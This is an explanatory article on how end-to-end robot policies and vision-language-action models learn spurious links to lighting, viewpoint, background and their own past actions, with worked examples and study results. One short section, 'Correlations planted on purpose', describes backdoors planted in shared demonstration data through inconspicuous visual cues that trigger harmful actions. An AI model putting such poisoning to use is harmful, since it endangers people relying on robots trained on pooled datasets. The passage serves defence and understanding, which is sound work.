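# Spurious pixel correlations in end-to-end robot policies: overfitting to lighting and other irrelevant image features

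## What is a spurious pixel correlation?

An end-to-end robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands. The network isn't told which parts of an image matter, so training strengthens its reliance on any pixel pattern that helps it produce the right action. Some of these patterns have nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of the light, the tablecloth or the angle of the camera. A spurious pixel correlation is a link between an irrelevant pattern and a particular action that happens to hold in the training data. A policy that relies on this link will act wrongly when the pattern and the correct action no longer go together.

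In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. They used a simulator that reproduces scenes from two parts of that collection, Bridge and RT-1. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, all three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task found only in RT-1.

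Some feature of the scene must have outweighed the words. Xing and colleagues do not know which one, and they list this as a limitation, so they also built a case on a real arm where they knew the misleading feature in advance. They recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by a left-hand camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag there, all filmed by a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration. They used these recordings to train π0, a large policy that already had extensive training on robot data, and then swapped the cameras. The robot now tended to fetch the bag that went with the camera angle, regardless of the instruction, and its success rate in a set-up of this kind was 0.2.

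### From pixels to motor commands

In conventional robot software, one program estimates where the object is, another computes a movement towards it, and an engineer can check the estimate in between. An end-to-end policy has no such intermediate estimate to check. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) showed why people accept this. Its seven-layer network, with about 92,000 adjustable parameters, was small by present standards. It took an ordinary colour image, without depth, together with readings from the robot's joints, and computed torques for the seven joints of an arm 20 times a second. The robot learned to hang up a coat hanger, push a block into a shape-sorting cube, hook a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. With the end-to-end network, the block went in on 96.3% of trials at the training positions. When the researchers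 instead trained the vision part separately to estimate the object's position and passed that estimate to the controller, the block never went in. The estimate was accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres.

Levine and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves a numerical score by trial and error, to find good movements for known object positions. They then used supervised learning to train the network to reproduce those movements from images. Many later policies use only imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records images and actions, and training then adjusts the network until its output matches the recorded actions. In both cases, training corrects the network only for wrong actions, so it doesn't penalise a right action based on irrelevant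 pixels.

Levine and colleagues recognized this danger at the time. During training the robot held the target object in its left gripper, so the left arm moved in the image whenever the object did. They covered that arm with cloth to stop the policy from associating its appearance with the object's position. They also tested the finished policies with visual distractors, such as clutter on the table or clothes on the rack. The success rate stayed at 100% on the coat hanger task, but fell from 96.3% to 87.5% on the cube task, from 91.1% to 78.3% on the hammer task and from 88.9% to 62.5% on the bottle cap task. The policies performed poorly when the backdrop changed drastically or when distractors touched or hid the object. They proposed training in more varied surroundings and artificially altering the training images, which are still the first remedies people try.

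However, they found that the end-to-end network placed more of its visual reference points on the relevant objects, and fewer on the background, than the network trained only to estimate position. Training from pixels to torques leads a policy to rely on the background only if the background correlates with the actions in the training data.

Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take a written instruction as well as images. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) describes the design these models share. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, encodes the camera image and the instruction, and either the same network or a separate one attached to it computes the actions. The instruction is supposed to determine the task, but if the image alone identifies the task during training, the policy does not need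 to use the instruction.

Some robots use RGB-D images, which add the measured distance to the surface to each pixel's red, green and blue values. The colour values are still sensitive to lighting. *R3D* (2026), a study of policies that work from 3D data, gives the example of a robot that needs colour to stack a blue toy block on a red one, even though lighting easily disturbs colour. In the simulations of *Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners* (2024), policies with RGB-D input still performed worse under a spotlight or in a darker scene.

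### Relevant factors, irrelevant factors and shortcuts

Xing and colleagues give the idea a compact form. Let *x* be everything the policy receives, the image and any instruction, and let *y* be the correct action. A set of underlying factors generates *x*. Write *u* for the factors that causally influence the correct action, such as the position of the target object and the instruction, and *v* for all the others, such as background, viewpoint and light. Then

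*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *u*).

Once *u* is known, *v* adds no information about what the robot should do. But a trained policy π assigns its own probabilities to actions, π(*y* | *x*), and these may depend on *v* anyway. They do if π(*y* | *x*) ≠ π(*y* | *u*). For example, the robot moves differently when the lamp changes, even though the mug and the instruction stay the same.

What counts as *u* and what counts as *v* depends on the task. Colour belongs to *u* when the instruction names a blue block and to *v* when any block will do. The division can also change partway through a task. In *ActionFlow* (2024), a robot with a camera on its wrist learned to grasp a mug and hang it up. The robot needs the camera view to grasp the mug, but afterwards the view is useful only for showing how the mug sits in the gripper. *ActionFlow* found that the image network picked up spurious correlations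 from background pixels during the approach to the hanger, which harmed performance. The fix was to black out every pixel outside a central 30 by 30 patch once the gripper had closed.

Dependence on *v* alone is too broad a test for a shortcut, because a policy that behaves erratically in the dark also depends on *v*, even though it may have learned nothing false about darkness. Xing and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training data in which *u* and *v* are not independent, so that *v* carries information about the action. Gerigk and colleagues test for shortcuts by pairing each task with the visual cue of the other task. They record a shortcut only when the robot attempts the task that matches the cue, not when it fails in another way, such as grasping at empty space.

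### Three ways to record the same kitchen

Suppose a robot arm clears mugs from a kitchen counter, putting clean ones on the shelf and stained ones in the sink. Its actions should depend on where the mug is and whether it is stained, but not on the light, which comes from the window in the morning and a yellowish ceiling lamp in the evening. A person records a hundred demonstrations, half with clean mugs and half with stained ones.

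If the person records all the clean mugs in the morning and all the stained ones in the evening, light and action vary together. The rules "stained means sink" and "yellow light means sink" both fit the recordings perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the intended one. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a similar example with simple drawings, where every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so a network meant to recognise shapes can rely on colour instead. In the kitchen, the robot can likewise learn a shortcut based on the light. The sign of this shortcut is that the robot smoothly carries a clean mug to the sink because it is evening.

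If all hundred recordings date from the morning, the light never varies, so the policy cannot learn a link between light and action. The evening lamp is merely unfamiliar. It produces pixel values outside the range of the training data, which makes the network's output unpredictable. The robot may cope, close its gripper beside the mug or stop halfway. More recordings of the same morning will not help, because the light is the same in all of them.

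If the person records clean and stained mugs equally often in both kinds of light, the light varies independently of the action. A rule based on the lamp then predicts the action no better than chance, while a rule based on stains works in either light, so the policy can learn to ignore the light. It may then also work under a third lamp that was not in the training data, but this isn't guaranteed.

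These distinctions come from research on image classifiers. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, separate spurious correlation from unseen data shift, in which a factor takes values during use that were absent from training. They apply the latter term only if training contained at least two values of the factor, because a network must be trained on several values before it can learn that the factor does not matter. By that standard, the kitchen recorded only in the morning is harder than an ordinary unseen data shift. They also define an intermediate condition, low-data drift, in which some values are rare, as with three evening recordings among a hundred. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) uses the terms correlation shift, for a changed link between familiar features, and diversity shift, for patterns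 unseen in training. It also reports that classifiers tested on skin-cancer images had learned the sound features but still used the spurious ones whenever the test images contained them. By analogy, a mug-clearing robot could be able to recognise stains and still rely on the lamp.

A spurious correlation can cause failures even if it is imperfect. In a real-robot experiment from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), an arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials against the white background, which was associated with horizontal pulling. It often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, causing that book to fall. The researchers traced the failures to demonstrations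 of horizontal pulls in front of white and rebalanced the data accordingly, which raised the success rate to 84%. This improvement makes the correlation a much more convincing cause of the failures than general difficulty with the shelf.

Real datasets differ in whether irrelevant image features change along with the task. Xing and colleagues examined three parts of Open X-Embodiment. In Language Table, the lighting changes only occasionally and independently of the tasks, which they judge harmless. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moved about in the background, and the changes they caused coincided with changes of task. In CMU Stretch, the scene and the task changed together. The last two resemble the kitchen with clean mornings and stained evenings, though nobody set them up that way on purpose. Xing and colleagues observed these patterns in the recordings but did not train a policy on each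 part to see which shortcuts it would learn.

Relying on a shortcut and seeing an unfamiliar image can both lower a policy's success rate. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by checking which task the robot attempted. They trained a VLA in simulation on two groups of tasks, one seen only from the left and the other only from the right, and then swapped the views. The success rate was zero, and the policy scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means that the robot always does the task paired with the view in training. An unfamiliar view alone would be unlikely to make the robot do the other task so reliably.

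*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) reports that changing image brightness cut the success rates of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, by 48% and 75%, and attributes the drops to spurious correlations. That may be right, but the drops alone do not establish it. That would take evidence that brightness varied with the action in the training data, or that the robots carry out some other learned task when the image darkens.

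Whether a policy learns a shortcut depends on its network and earlier training as well as on the correlations in its data. Gerigk and colleagues trained seven VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then tested each task from the other's viewpoint. Some models relied largely on the viewpoint. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, showed no shortcut behaviour, and neither did a version of it whose action-producing part started from random values.

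### How light reaches the pixels

Light is an awkward irrelevant factor because it does not sit in a corner of the image like a distracting object. It enters every pixel. For a matt surface, the light that reaches the camera is the product of two quantities: the reflectance of the surface, meaning the fraction of incoming light that it sends back, and the illumination that falls on it. The camera multiplies this product by an exposure factor, which depends on shutter time, aperture and amplification. It then multiplies red, green and blue by separate white-balance factors, which should make a white object look white under a coloured lamp. Finally it compresses the result by a power law known as gamma encoding, which gives dark tones more of the available values. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1 and the common exponent of 2.2, a simplified camera computes for each colour

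pixel value = 255 × (gain × reflectance × illumination)^(1/2.2),

where the gain combines exposure and white balance.

If the light halves while the exposure stays locked, pixel values are multiplied by 0.5^(1/2.2), or about 0.73. A pixel at 160 drops to about 117, rather than 80, and a neighbouring pixel at 140 drops to about 102. The edge between them stays in place, but the step across it shrinks from 20 to 15. A person sees the same mug, a little darker, but for a network trained only at the higher light level, nearly every number in the input has changed.

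Colour shifts follow the same arithmetic. If the evening lamp gives as much red light as daylight but half as much blue, and the white balance is still set for daylight, a grey worktop that measured 160 in each channel stays at 160 in red and falls to 117 in blue. This yellow cast covers the whole picture, so averaging all the pixels is enough to distinguish morning from evening, while finding a coffee stain takes far more computation.

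Automatic camera settings can undo such changes and can also introduce new ones. If the light halves uniformly, a camera that doubles its exposure restores the pixel value of 160. But automatic exposure depends on the whole picture, so an object irrelevant to the task can change the mug's pixels. If someone puts a large white plate on the counter, the camera shortens the exposure and the mug darkens in the image, even though the light on it hasn't changed. Similarly, automatic white balance can correct for a yellow tablecloth as if the light were yellow, which changes the mug's color in the image.

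Shadows and highlights affect only parts of an image. A shadow reduces the illumination on part of a surface and creates an edge where the object has none, and the robot's own arm casts shadows that move with it. Because a pixel's value depends only on the product of illumination and reflectance, a clean patch that reflects 60% of the light gives the same value in half-shadow as a stained patch that reflects 30% in full light. The two can be distinguished only by their surroundings. Highlights come from mirror-like reflection on glaze, metal or plastic. They add light in the lamp's colour, not the object's, and shift across the surface when the camera moves. Where a highlight is too bright to record, the pixel value is capped at 255 and surface detail is lost.

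*Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tests policies under much of this range of unseen light with a programmable LED panel: light from the side with strong shadows, a blue highlight on one region, dim light, and pure red, green or blue. One of the baseline policies did much worse under the side light and the blue highlight but not under the dim light. This fits the arithmetic, since dimming scales the picture fairly evenly while shadows and highlights add structure, but a single policy is weak evidence. Where pure red light is the only source, there is no green or blue light to reflect, so a blue block and a black one look alike, and no amount of training can enable a policy to tell them apart from that image.

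## Why do policies learn from irrelevant pixels?

Two rules can fit the recordings equally well, as "stained means sink" and "yellow light means sink" can in the kitchen. The training procedure then determines which one the robot learns, and it tends to favour the rule based on the feature with the largest effect on the input. This can be shown even with a policy that has only two adjustable numbers.

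### A policy with two weights

This example is an illustration, not an experiment. A gripper slides along a rail and must stop at an object at position *p*, so the correct action is simply *p*. The policy also receives the lighting level *l*, which is irrelevant, but in every recording the two happen to be equal. Lighting alters the whole image and the object only a small part of it, so let lighting enter ten times as strongly:

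action = *w*₁ × *p* + *w*₂ × 10*l*.

Since *p* = *l* in training, the action is (*w*₁ + 10*w*₂) × *p*, and the policy is perfect whenever *w*₁ + 10*w*₂ = 1. The intended weights, 1 and 0, satisfy this, but so do infinitely many other pairs, including 0 and 0.1, which ignore the object.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. Because the lighting input is ten times as large, every step moves *w*₂ ten times as far as *w*₁. If both start at zero, *w*₂ is always 10*w*₁, and training ends where *w*₁ + 100*w*₁ = 1. The result is

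action = *p*/101 + 100*l*/101.

This policy reproduces every recording exactly. But if the object moves to 30 while the lighting level stays at 10, the gripper stops at about 10.2.

The factor of ten could arise from the number of pixels each feature affects. The formula is the same if the object affects one pixel and the light affects a hundred, all equally strongly, because the 101 weights then grow at the same rate. A real network is far more complicated, but a real lamp does affect every pixel, and a mug may cover only a small fraction of them.

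*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) points out that when a linear model has many perfect fits, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, that fit relies on lighting, because lighting needs only a small weight to have a large effect. The preference for small weights therefore leads training to a fit that doesn't generalise, although the paper suggests one could hope it would steer training away from such fits.

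*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument for linear policies. If some inputs in the recordings are exact linear combinations of others, then there are nonzero weights *V* for which *MV* = 0, where *M* is the matrix of all recorded inputs. Adding *V* to the correct weights *W** changes no action in training, but it changes the actions once the inputs stop varying together. In the paper's example, a cup always stands next to a bowl, so the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl and then fail when someone takes the bowl away.

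Such a *V* exists only when the inputs are exactly dependent, and a few recordings that break the pattern make the correct weights the only perfect fit again. Dai and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the problem to any non-zero correlation and conclude that further demonstrations can't help.

However, training may take a very long time to find that fit. Suppose that lighting in the two-weight example differs from the object's position by a small random amount, with 1% of the position's variance. Gradient descent still goes almost straight to the old shortcut, where about 1% of the initial error remains. That last 1% then shrinks roughly ten thousand times more slowly than the rest did, so training would appear to have finished. This may partly explain why an imperfect correlation, such as the one between background colour and pulling direction in the bookshelf experiment,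 can still mislead a policy.

Xing and colleagues use a similar linear analysis to explain why their policies followed the scene rather than the instruction. If two sub-datasets lie *t* times as far apart in some feature, the first training step on that feature's weight becomes about *t* times as large. They find that images from different sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment lie farther apart than the instructions do, so a policy should learn to use the images first. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. The analysis covers only the start of training in a linear model, and the distances between images and between instructions are hard to compare because they were measured with different pretrained networks.

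### How much does the light reveal about the task?

The strength of a feature matters only if the feature goes along with the action, and how closely it does so depends on how people collected the recordings. Xing and colleagues quantify this with two ideas from information theory. The entropy *H* of a factor is the average number of bits needed to specify its value: 0 if it never changes, 1 for two equally likely values and 2 for four. The mutual information *I*(*u*, *v*) is the number of bits that one learns about the relevant factors *u* from seeing the irrelevant factors *v*. They normalise it as

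2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)),

which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Now take a dataset made of two equally large sub-datasets that have no value of *u* or *v* in common. Within each sub-dataset, *u* and *v* are independent. Xing and colleagues prove that the normalised mutual information is then

4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the sum of four entropies, those of *u* and of *v* within each sub-dataset. The proof is short. Seeing *v* is enough to identify the sub-dataset, which is worth exactly one bit, and independence rules out learning anything more. The entropy of *u* over the whole dataset is the average of its two internal entropies plus one bit for the choice of sub-dataset, and the same holds for *v*. The normalised value is therefore 2 / (*C*/2 + 2), which equals the formula above.

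In the kitchen, let the person record clean mugs in the morning and stained ones in the evening, and never put a mug in the same place in both sessions. If all the options within a session are equally likely, the formula gives these values:

| Mug positions per session | Light levels per session | *C* in bits | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
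| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/3 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that more diversity within each sub-dataset weakens the spurious correlation. The ratio falls because the amount that the light does not reveal grows, while the mutual information stays at one bit in every row. With four positions per session, a policy that used only the light would often reach for the wrong place, and training would correct it. But the choice between shelf and sink still matches the light perfectly, so the robot could learn to find the mug by looking at it and still use the light to choose the mug's destination.

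Their other result concerns sub-datasets that share some values. It states that the normalised mutual information is at most

1 − *C* / (*C* + 4 − *S*),

where *S* measures the overlap. To compute *S*, take every value of *u* that occurs in both sub-datasets, add up its frequencies in the two, do the same for *v*, and sum the results. *S* is 0 without any overlap and 4 when both sub-datasets contain exactly the same values. At 4 the bound is zero, which would mean that no correlation remains.

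A small example contradicts this. Suppose that both sessions include clean and stained mugs in both daylight and lamplight, because the person sometimes closes the blinds in the morning and sometimes starts the evening session before dark. In the morning session, 90% of the mugs are clean and 90% of the recordings are in daylight. In the evening session, both figures are 10%. Within each session, the type of mug and the light are independent. Over the whole dataset, 41% of the recordings show a clean mug in daylight, 41% a stained mug in lamplight, and 9% each of the other two combinations. The light alone predicts the type of mug 82% of the time. The normalised mutual information is about 0.32, although the bound requires it to be zero.

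Xing and colleagues state two assumptions, independence within each sub-dataset and equal weight for both, and the example satisfies them. Nothing in their appendix excludes it either. The error is in a step of the proof that sets the contribution of all shared values to zero, by treating the frequencies in one sub-dataset as if they held for the mixture. Writing *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the frequencies in the two sub-datasets and *p* for those in the whole, the correct relation is

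*p*(*u*, *v*) − *p*(*u*)*p*(*v*) = ¼ × [*p*₁(*u*) − *p*₂(*u*)] × [*p*₁(*v*) − *p*₂(*v*)].

In the example, this is ¼ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Clean mugs in daylight make up 41% of cases, 16 percentage points more than the 25% expected if cleanliness and lighting were independent.

The correlation disappears only if each value of one of the two factors is equally frequent in both sub-datasets. The advice to make sub-datasets overlap therefore has to be stricter, because it isn't enough for every session to contain a little of everything. However, only one factor needs to be balanced. If the person uses the same proportion of stained mugs at both times of day, the light can differ by any amount, and the mugs are easier to control than the daylight.

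Mutual information describes only the recordings, but what a policy learns from them also varies with the network, as Gerigk and colleagues showed with seven VLAs.

### Overfitting to the background

A policy can also learn to rely on irrelevant features of its surroundings because it was trained in too few environments. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting and found it in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. They used reinforcement learning to train a network on 47 levels, where it earned points for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, and background clouds and textures. All of these change as the character advances. A network given only the scoreboard as input could still reach the target score of 5,000 in training.

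Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The gains were real but modest, and the scores remained far below the training score, so the scoreboard was only a small part of the problem.

To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues keep the task fixed and change only how it looks. If *s* is the true state, such as the positions of all the objects, the observation in level θ is

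*h*(*f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*)).

The function *f* produces the features that look the same in every level, *g*_θ produces those that change from level to level, and *h* combines them. The outputs of *f* and *g*_θ both contain information about the state, so a policy can use either in any one level, but only a policy that relies on *f* alone will work in every level.

They analyse this first for a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and action, and the cost is a sum of squares. Here *f* and *g*_θ each multiply the state by a matrix, and the matrix for *g*_θ is drawn at random for each level. With a single training level, the policy can rely on the two parts in any proportion without performing worse on that level, as with position and lighting in the two-weight example.

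For a simplified version that lasts only one time step, Song and colleagues calculate the solution gradient descent reaches after training on *m* levels whose random matrices are at right angles to each other. Their derivation implies that, in the smallest-weight solution, *m*/(*m* + 1) of the correct response comes from the reliable features and 1/(*m* + 1) from the backgrounds seen in training. The background therefore supplies half of the response after training on one level and a tenth after training on nine. In a new level, the part of the response that depends on the background is no longer correct.

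Networks normally start from random weights rather than zero, which adds another source of error. Gradient descent changes weights only along directions that occur in the training images, so the weights along all other directions stay random. With ten state variables, a thousand irrelevant inputs, ten levels and starting weights of variance 1, the formula gives an expected loss of about 0.05 from the smallest-weight solution and 50 from the leftover random weights, compared with 5 for a policy that does nothing. The loss from the leftover weights shrinks in proportion to the variance of the starting weights. The failure they cause on unfamiliar images is different from a shortcut, in which the policy relies on backgrounds seen in training.

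In simulations of the full control problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding linear layers narrowed the gap, even though such layers don't let the policy compute anything new and only change the path that gradient descent takes.

Song and colleagues then trained neural networks to control simulated bodies, with ten training levels for each. Test performance improved markedly during training on some tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not on others. They also built artificial images in which one half came from *f* and the other from *g*_θ, and compared three convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The largest, with 823,000 parameters, generalised best and the smallest, with 600,000, worst. The smallest was better than the largest at memorising backgrounds, although a larger network might be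 expected to memorise more. When shown only the *g*_θ half, the smallest could memorise 30 levels, while the largest could not memorise two. The largest also had more residual layers, which add their input back to their output, so size alone may not explain the results.

Sixteen networks trained on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, all scored 9 or 10 in training but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new levels. CoinRun levels vary in layout as well as appearance, so appearance alone doesn't explain the drop. Still, policies with nearly identical training scores can generalize very differently. Most of this evidence comes from games and artificial observations, where the irrelevant part often occupies a fixed place in the input, which makes it easier to separate out than lighting.

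### When the cue is an effect of the action

An irrelevant feature can also be a consequence of the robot's own action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, the rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver's behaviour almost all the time. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never begins to brake. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better, despite having less information.

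De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion. More hours of driving, in other weather or on other roads, would not remove it, because the light would still come on whenever the driver brakes. An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand to see whether the driver brakes, would expose it. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy can predict the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions. Their remedy uses interventions to search for these causes.

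To test the idea, they added the expert's previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol in the image. Networks with this extra information had almost no error on demonstrations held out from training, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol was better at predicting the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played the game.

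The symbol was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the realistic scenery of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received the current image and the car's past positions, and the other received only the image. The network with the history had a lower prediction error on held-out driving (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove a little over half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, especially the number of collisions.

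A robot's camera images also contain traces of its recent actions, such as the arm's position, the arm's shadow on the counter and any motion blur. A policy can infer from these traces how the demonstrator was already moving, without learning the reason for the movement.

### Copying the previous action

Such traces are much clearer when a policy receives several recent images instead of one, because the difference between two frames shows the motion directly. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a common result they call the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the expert's last action. They expect this when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can easily recover past actions from the images.

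If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for another 30, that is 600 decisions at ten a second. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets only one of them wrong, when the light turns green. In use, the policy repeats its own previous action instead, so the car never starts moving.

Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robots, including a walker and a running half-cheetah. They trained policies on pairs of successive observations and then tried to predict each action from the nine before it. The policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for the half-cheetah, 8 times smaller for a one-legged hopper and nearly 40 times smaller for a humanoid. The more predictable a policy was relative to the expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walker fell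 after keeping its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some half-cheetahs never moved.

History gave the policies useful information as well as a shortcut. They needed some history because a single observation in these tests gave joint positions but not speeds. Adding it raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. For the walker, the reward rose from 363 to 592, still far below the expert's 2,428.

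The hopper results are the clearest evidence that copying did harm. When Wen and colleagues trained a policy to discard information about the previous action that it didn't need to predict the next one, its error on held-out demonstrations rose about tenfold, yet its average reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. These policies used joint positions rather than images. They report that the improvement with images was not yet significant, so their experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how much it matters in camera-based robots.

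### Why small errors grow

A robot's action changes what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Because of this feedback, called closed-loop control in robotics, a policy can predict recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail.

Suppose a policy makes a wrong move in 1% of the situations covered by the demonstrations, and a task takes 100 decisions, or five seconds at 20 decisions a second. If the robot recovered at once from each mistake, it would make one wrong move per attempt on average. If instead the first mistake took it into a situation that no demonstration covers, and every later move was wrong too, the average would be about 37. The error on recorded data is 1% in both cases. Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes.

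Shortcuts make errors worse because they remove the feedback that would correct them. Imagine a gripper that drifts 1 mm off course at every step. A policy that tracks the mug and corrects a fifth of the remaining error each time will settle at 5 mm off, where each correction cancels the 1 mm drift. A policy that steers by the lamp cannot correct the drift, because the lamp looks the same wherever the gripper is. After 100 steps, the gripper is 100 mm off and misses the mug. The two policies can look equally good on the demonstrator's recordings, because a person kept the gripper on course.

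Cues that depend on the robot's own actions create an even tighter feedback loop. If a car brakes only when its brake light is on, not braking keeps the light off, which in turn keeps the car from braking. De Haan and colleagues explain that the policy's actions change the distribution of states it encounters, so a correlation that held while the expert was in control may fail once the policy takes over. This can happen even if the lighting and background stay the same.

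### Correlations planted on purpose

Someone can also create a spurious correlation deliberately, by contributing demonstrations to a shared dataset in which an inconspicuous visual cue coincides with a harmful action. The policy would learn this pattern like any other that helps predict the recorded actions. Security researchers call such a hidden link a backdoor. It could be much harder to notice than an accidental shortcut. If a robot relies on lamplight to sort mugs, its mistakes will soon show because the lighting changes every evening, but a planted cue may be absent from every ordinary test, leaving the robot's success rate looking normal. Collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which pool recordings from many groups, are difficult to inspect by hand for such cues. Balanced data would weaken a planted correlation just as it weakens an accidental one, but only if the cue also appears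 often enough alongside the correct action, which nobody can arrange without knowing what the cue is.

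## How much does changed lighting reduce success?

In tests under changed lighting, robot policies have shown anything from no measurable loss of success to complete failure. Much of this variation comes from how researchers changed the light and how much of the change reached the policy's inputs.

### One robot copes, another fails

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, found one of the milder effects of changed lighting. They trained an RT-1-type network, which takes an instruction and the six latest camera images, on more than 115,000 human demonstrations. A wheeled robot with cameras in its head then had to pick up one of six named objects, such as a Pepsi can, from the top of a cabinet. They changed one feature of the scene at a time: they lit it with bright LED lamps and coloured filters, which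 changed its tint and shadows, covered the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper, added new objects as distractors, or turned the robot's head to change the camera pose.

They report percentages, but their procedure fixes the number of trials. Two trials for each of the six objects make 12 per condition, and they tried two new lightings, two new camera poses and three versions of everything else. The percentages then correspond to whole numbers of successes:

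| Condition | Successes | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 11 | 12 | 91.7% |
| New background | 32 | 36 | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 20 | 24 | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 29 | 36 | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 19 | 36 | 52.8% |
| New camera pose | 11 | 24 | 45.8% |

Another 72 trials combined two changes, which makes 240 trials per policy. Across six policies, that matches the reported total of 1,440.

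With so few trials, the 8-point drop under new lighting could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change from 11 out of 12 successes to 20 out of 24 runs from a 29-point loss to a 21-point gain. The loss from new table textures is more certain, with an interval of 8 to 56 points. The policy also did better under new lighting than with new table textures, with an interval of 6 to 49 points for the difference. Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat all trials as independent although there were only two new lightings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that those two lightings were easier for this policy than a patterned cabinet top, but it is weak evidence of how much changed lighting reduces success in general.

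Xie and colleagues found a similar order in their simulator, Factor World, which let them test each factor at 100 new values. Lighting, backgrounds and distractors caused smaller losses than table textures and camera positions. With demonstrations from five environments, the generalisation gap (the success rate under training conditions minus the rate under changed conditions) was about 0.4 for the hardest factor. With 100 environments, it fell below 0.1 for every factor. But the simulated lighting varied only in the strength of its ambient and diffuse parts, which is a gentler change than coloured lamps that cast shadows.

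*Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* tested a robot that had to lift a plastic pear onto a plate with a suction gripper and, in a second task, fit a black square nut over a red peg. Its policy saw the scene through one fixed external camera and learned each task from 200 demonstrations in white light, with random cropping as the only image augmentation. In white light, it completed 60% of the pear trials and 85% of the nut trials. In dim light, those rates fell to 50% and 55%. It completed no trials of either task under a strong lamp from the side, with a blue highlight on part of the scene, or when the only light was red, green or blue.

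Each task was run 20 times under each light. With no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%, but the collapse is real. The arm also failed early in the task under the side lamp. It never reached the pear or nut, though it did so every time in white light and nearly every time in dim light. It typically went straight to the plate or the peg without touching the object.

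All the demonstrations took place in the same white light, so the lamp's light was merely new to the policy, as in the case of the kitchen recorded only in the morning. The behaviour still looks like a shortcut, because the arm performs a practised part of the task at the wrong moment. The policy may have been unable to find the object in the unfamiliar image and fallen back on the part of the movement that depends least on the object's position.

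### Simulated lighting

Simulators allow many more trials, but they have not settled how much changed lighting reduces success. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Thomason and Duan, 2024) tested five policies on 20 simulated tasks with 14 kinds of change. Success rates fell by 30 to 50% across these changes, and the most damaging were changes to the lighting, the number of distractors and the colour of the target object.

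*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking. It alters seven features of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which recent VLAs score close to 100%. The lighting changes alter the light's colour and direction and the strength of highlights, and switch shadows on or off. The paper tests ten policies, including several variants of OpenVLA-OFT, which is OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning procedure.

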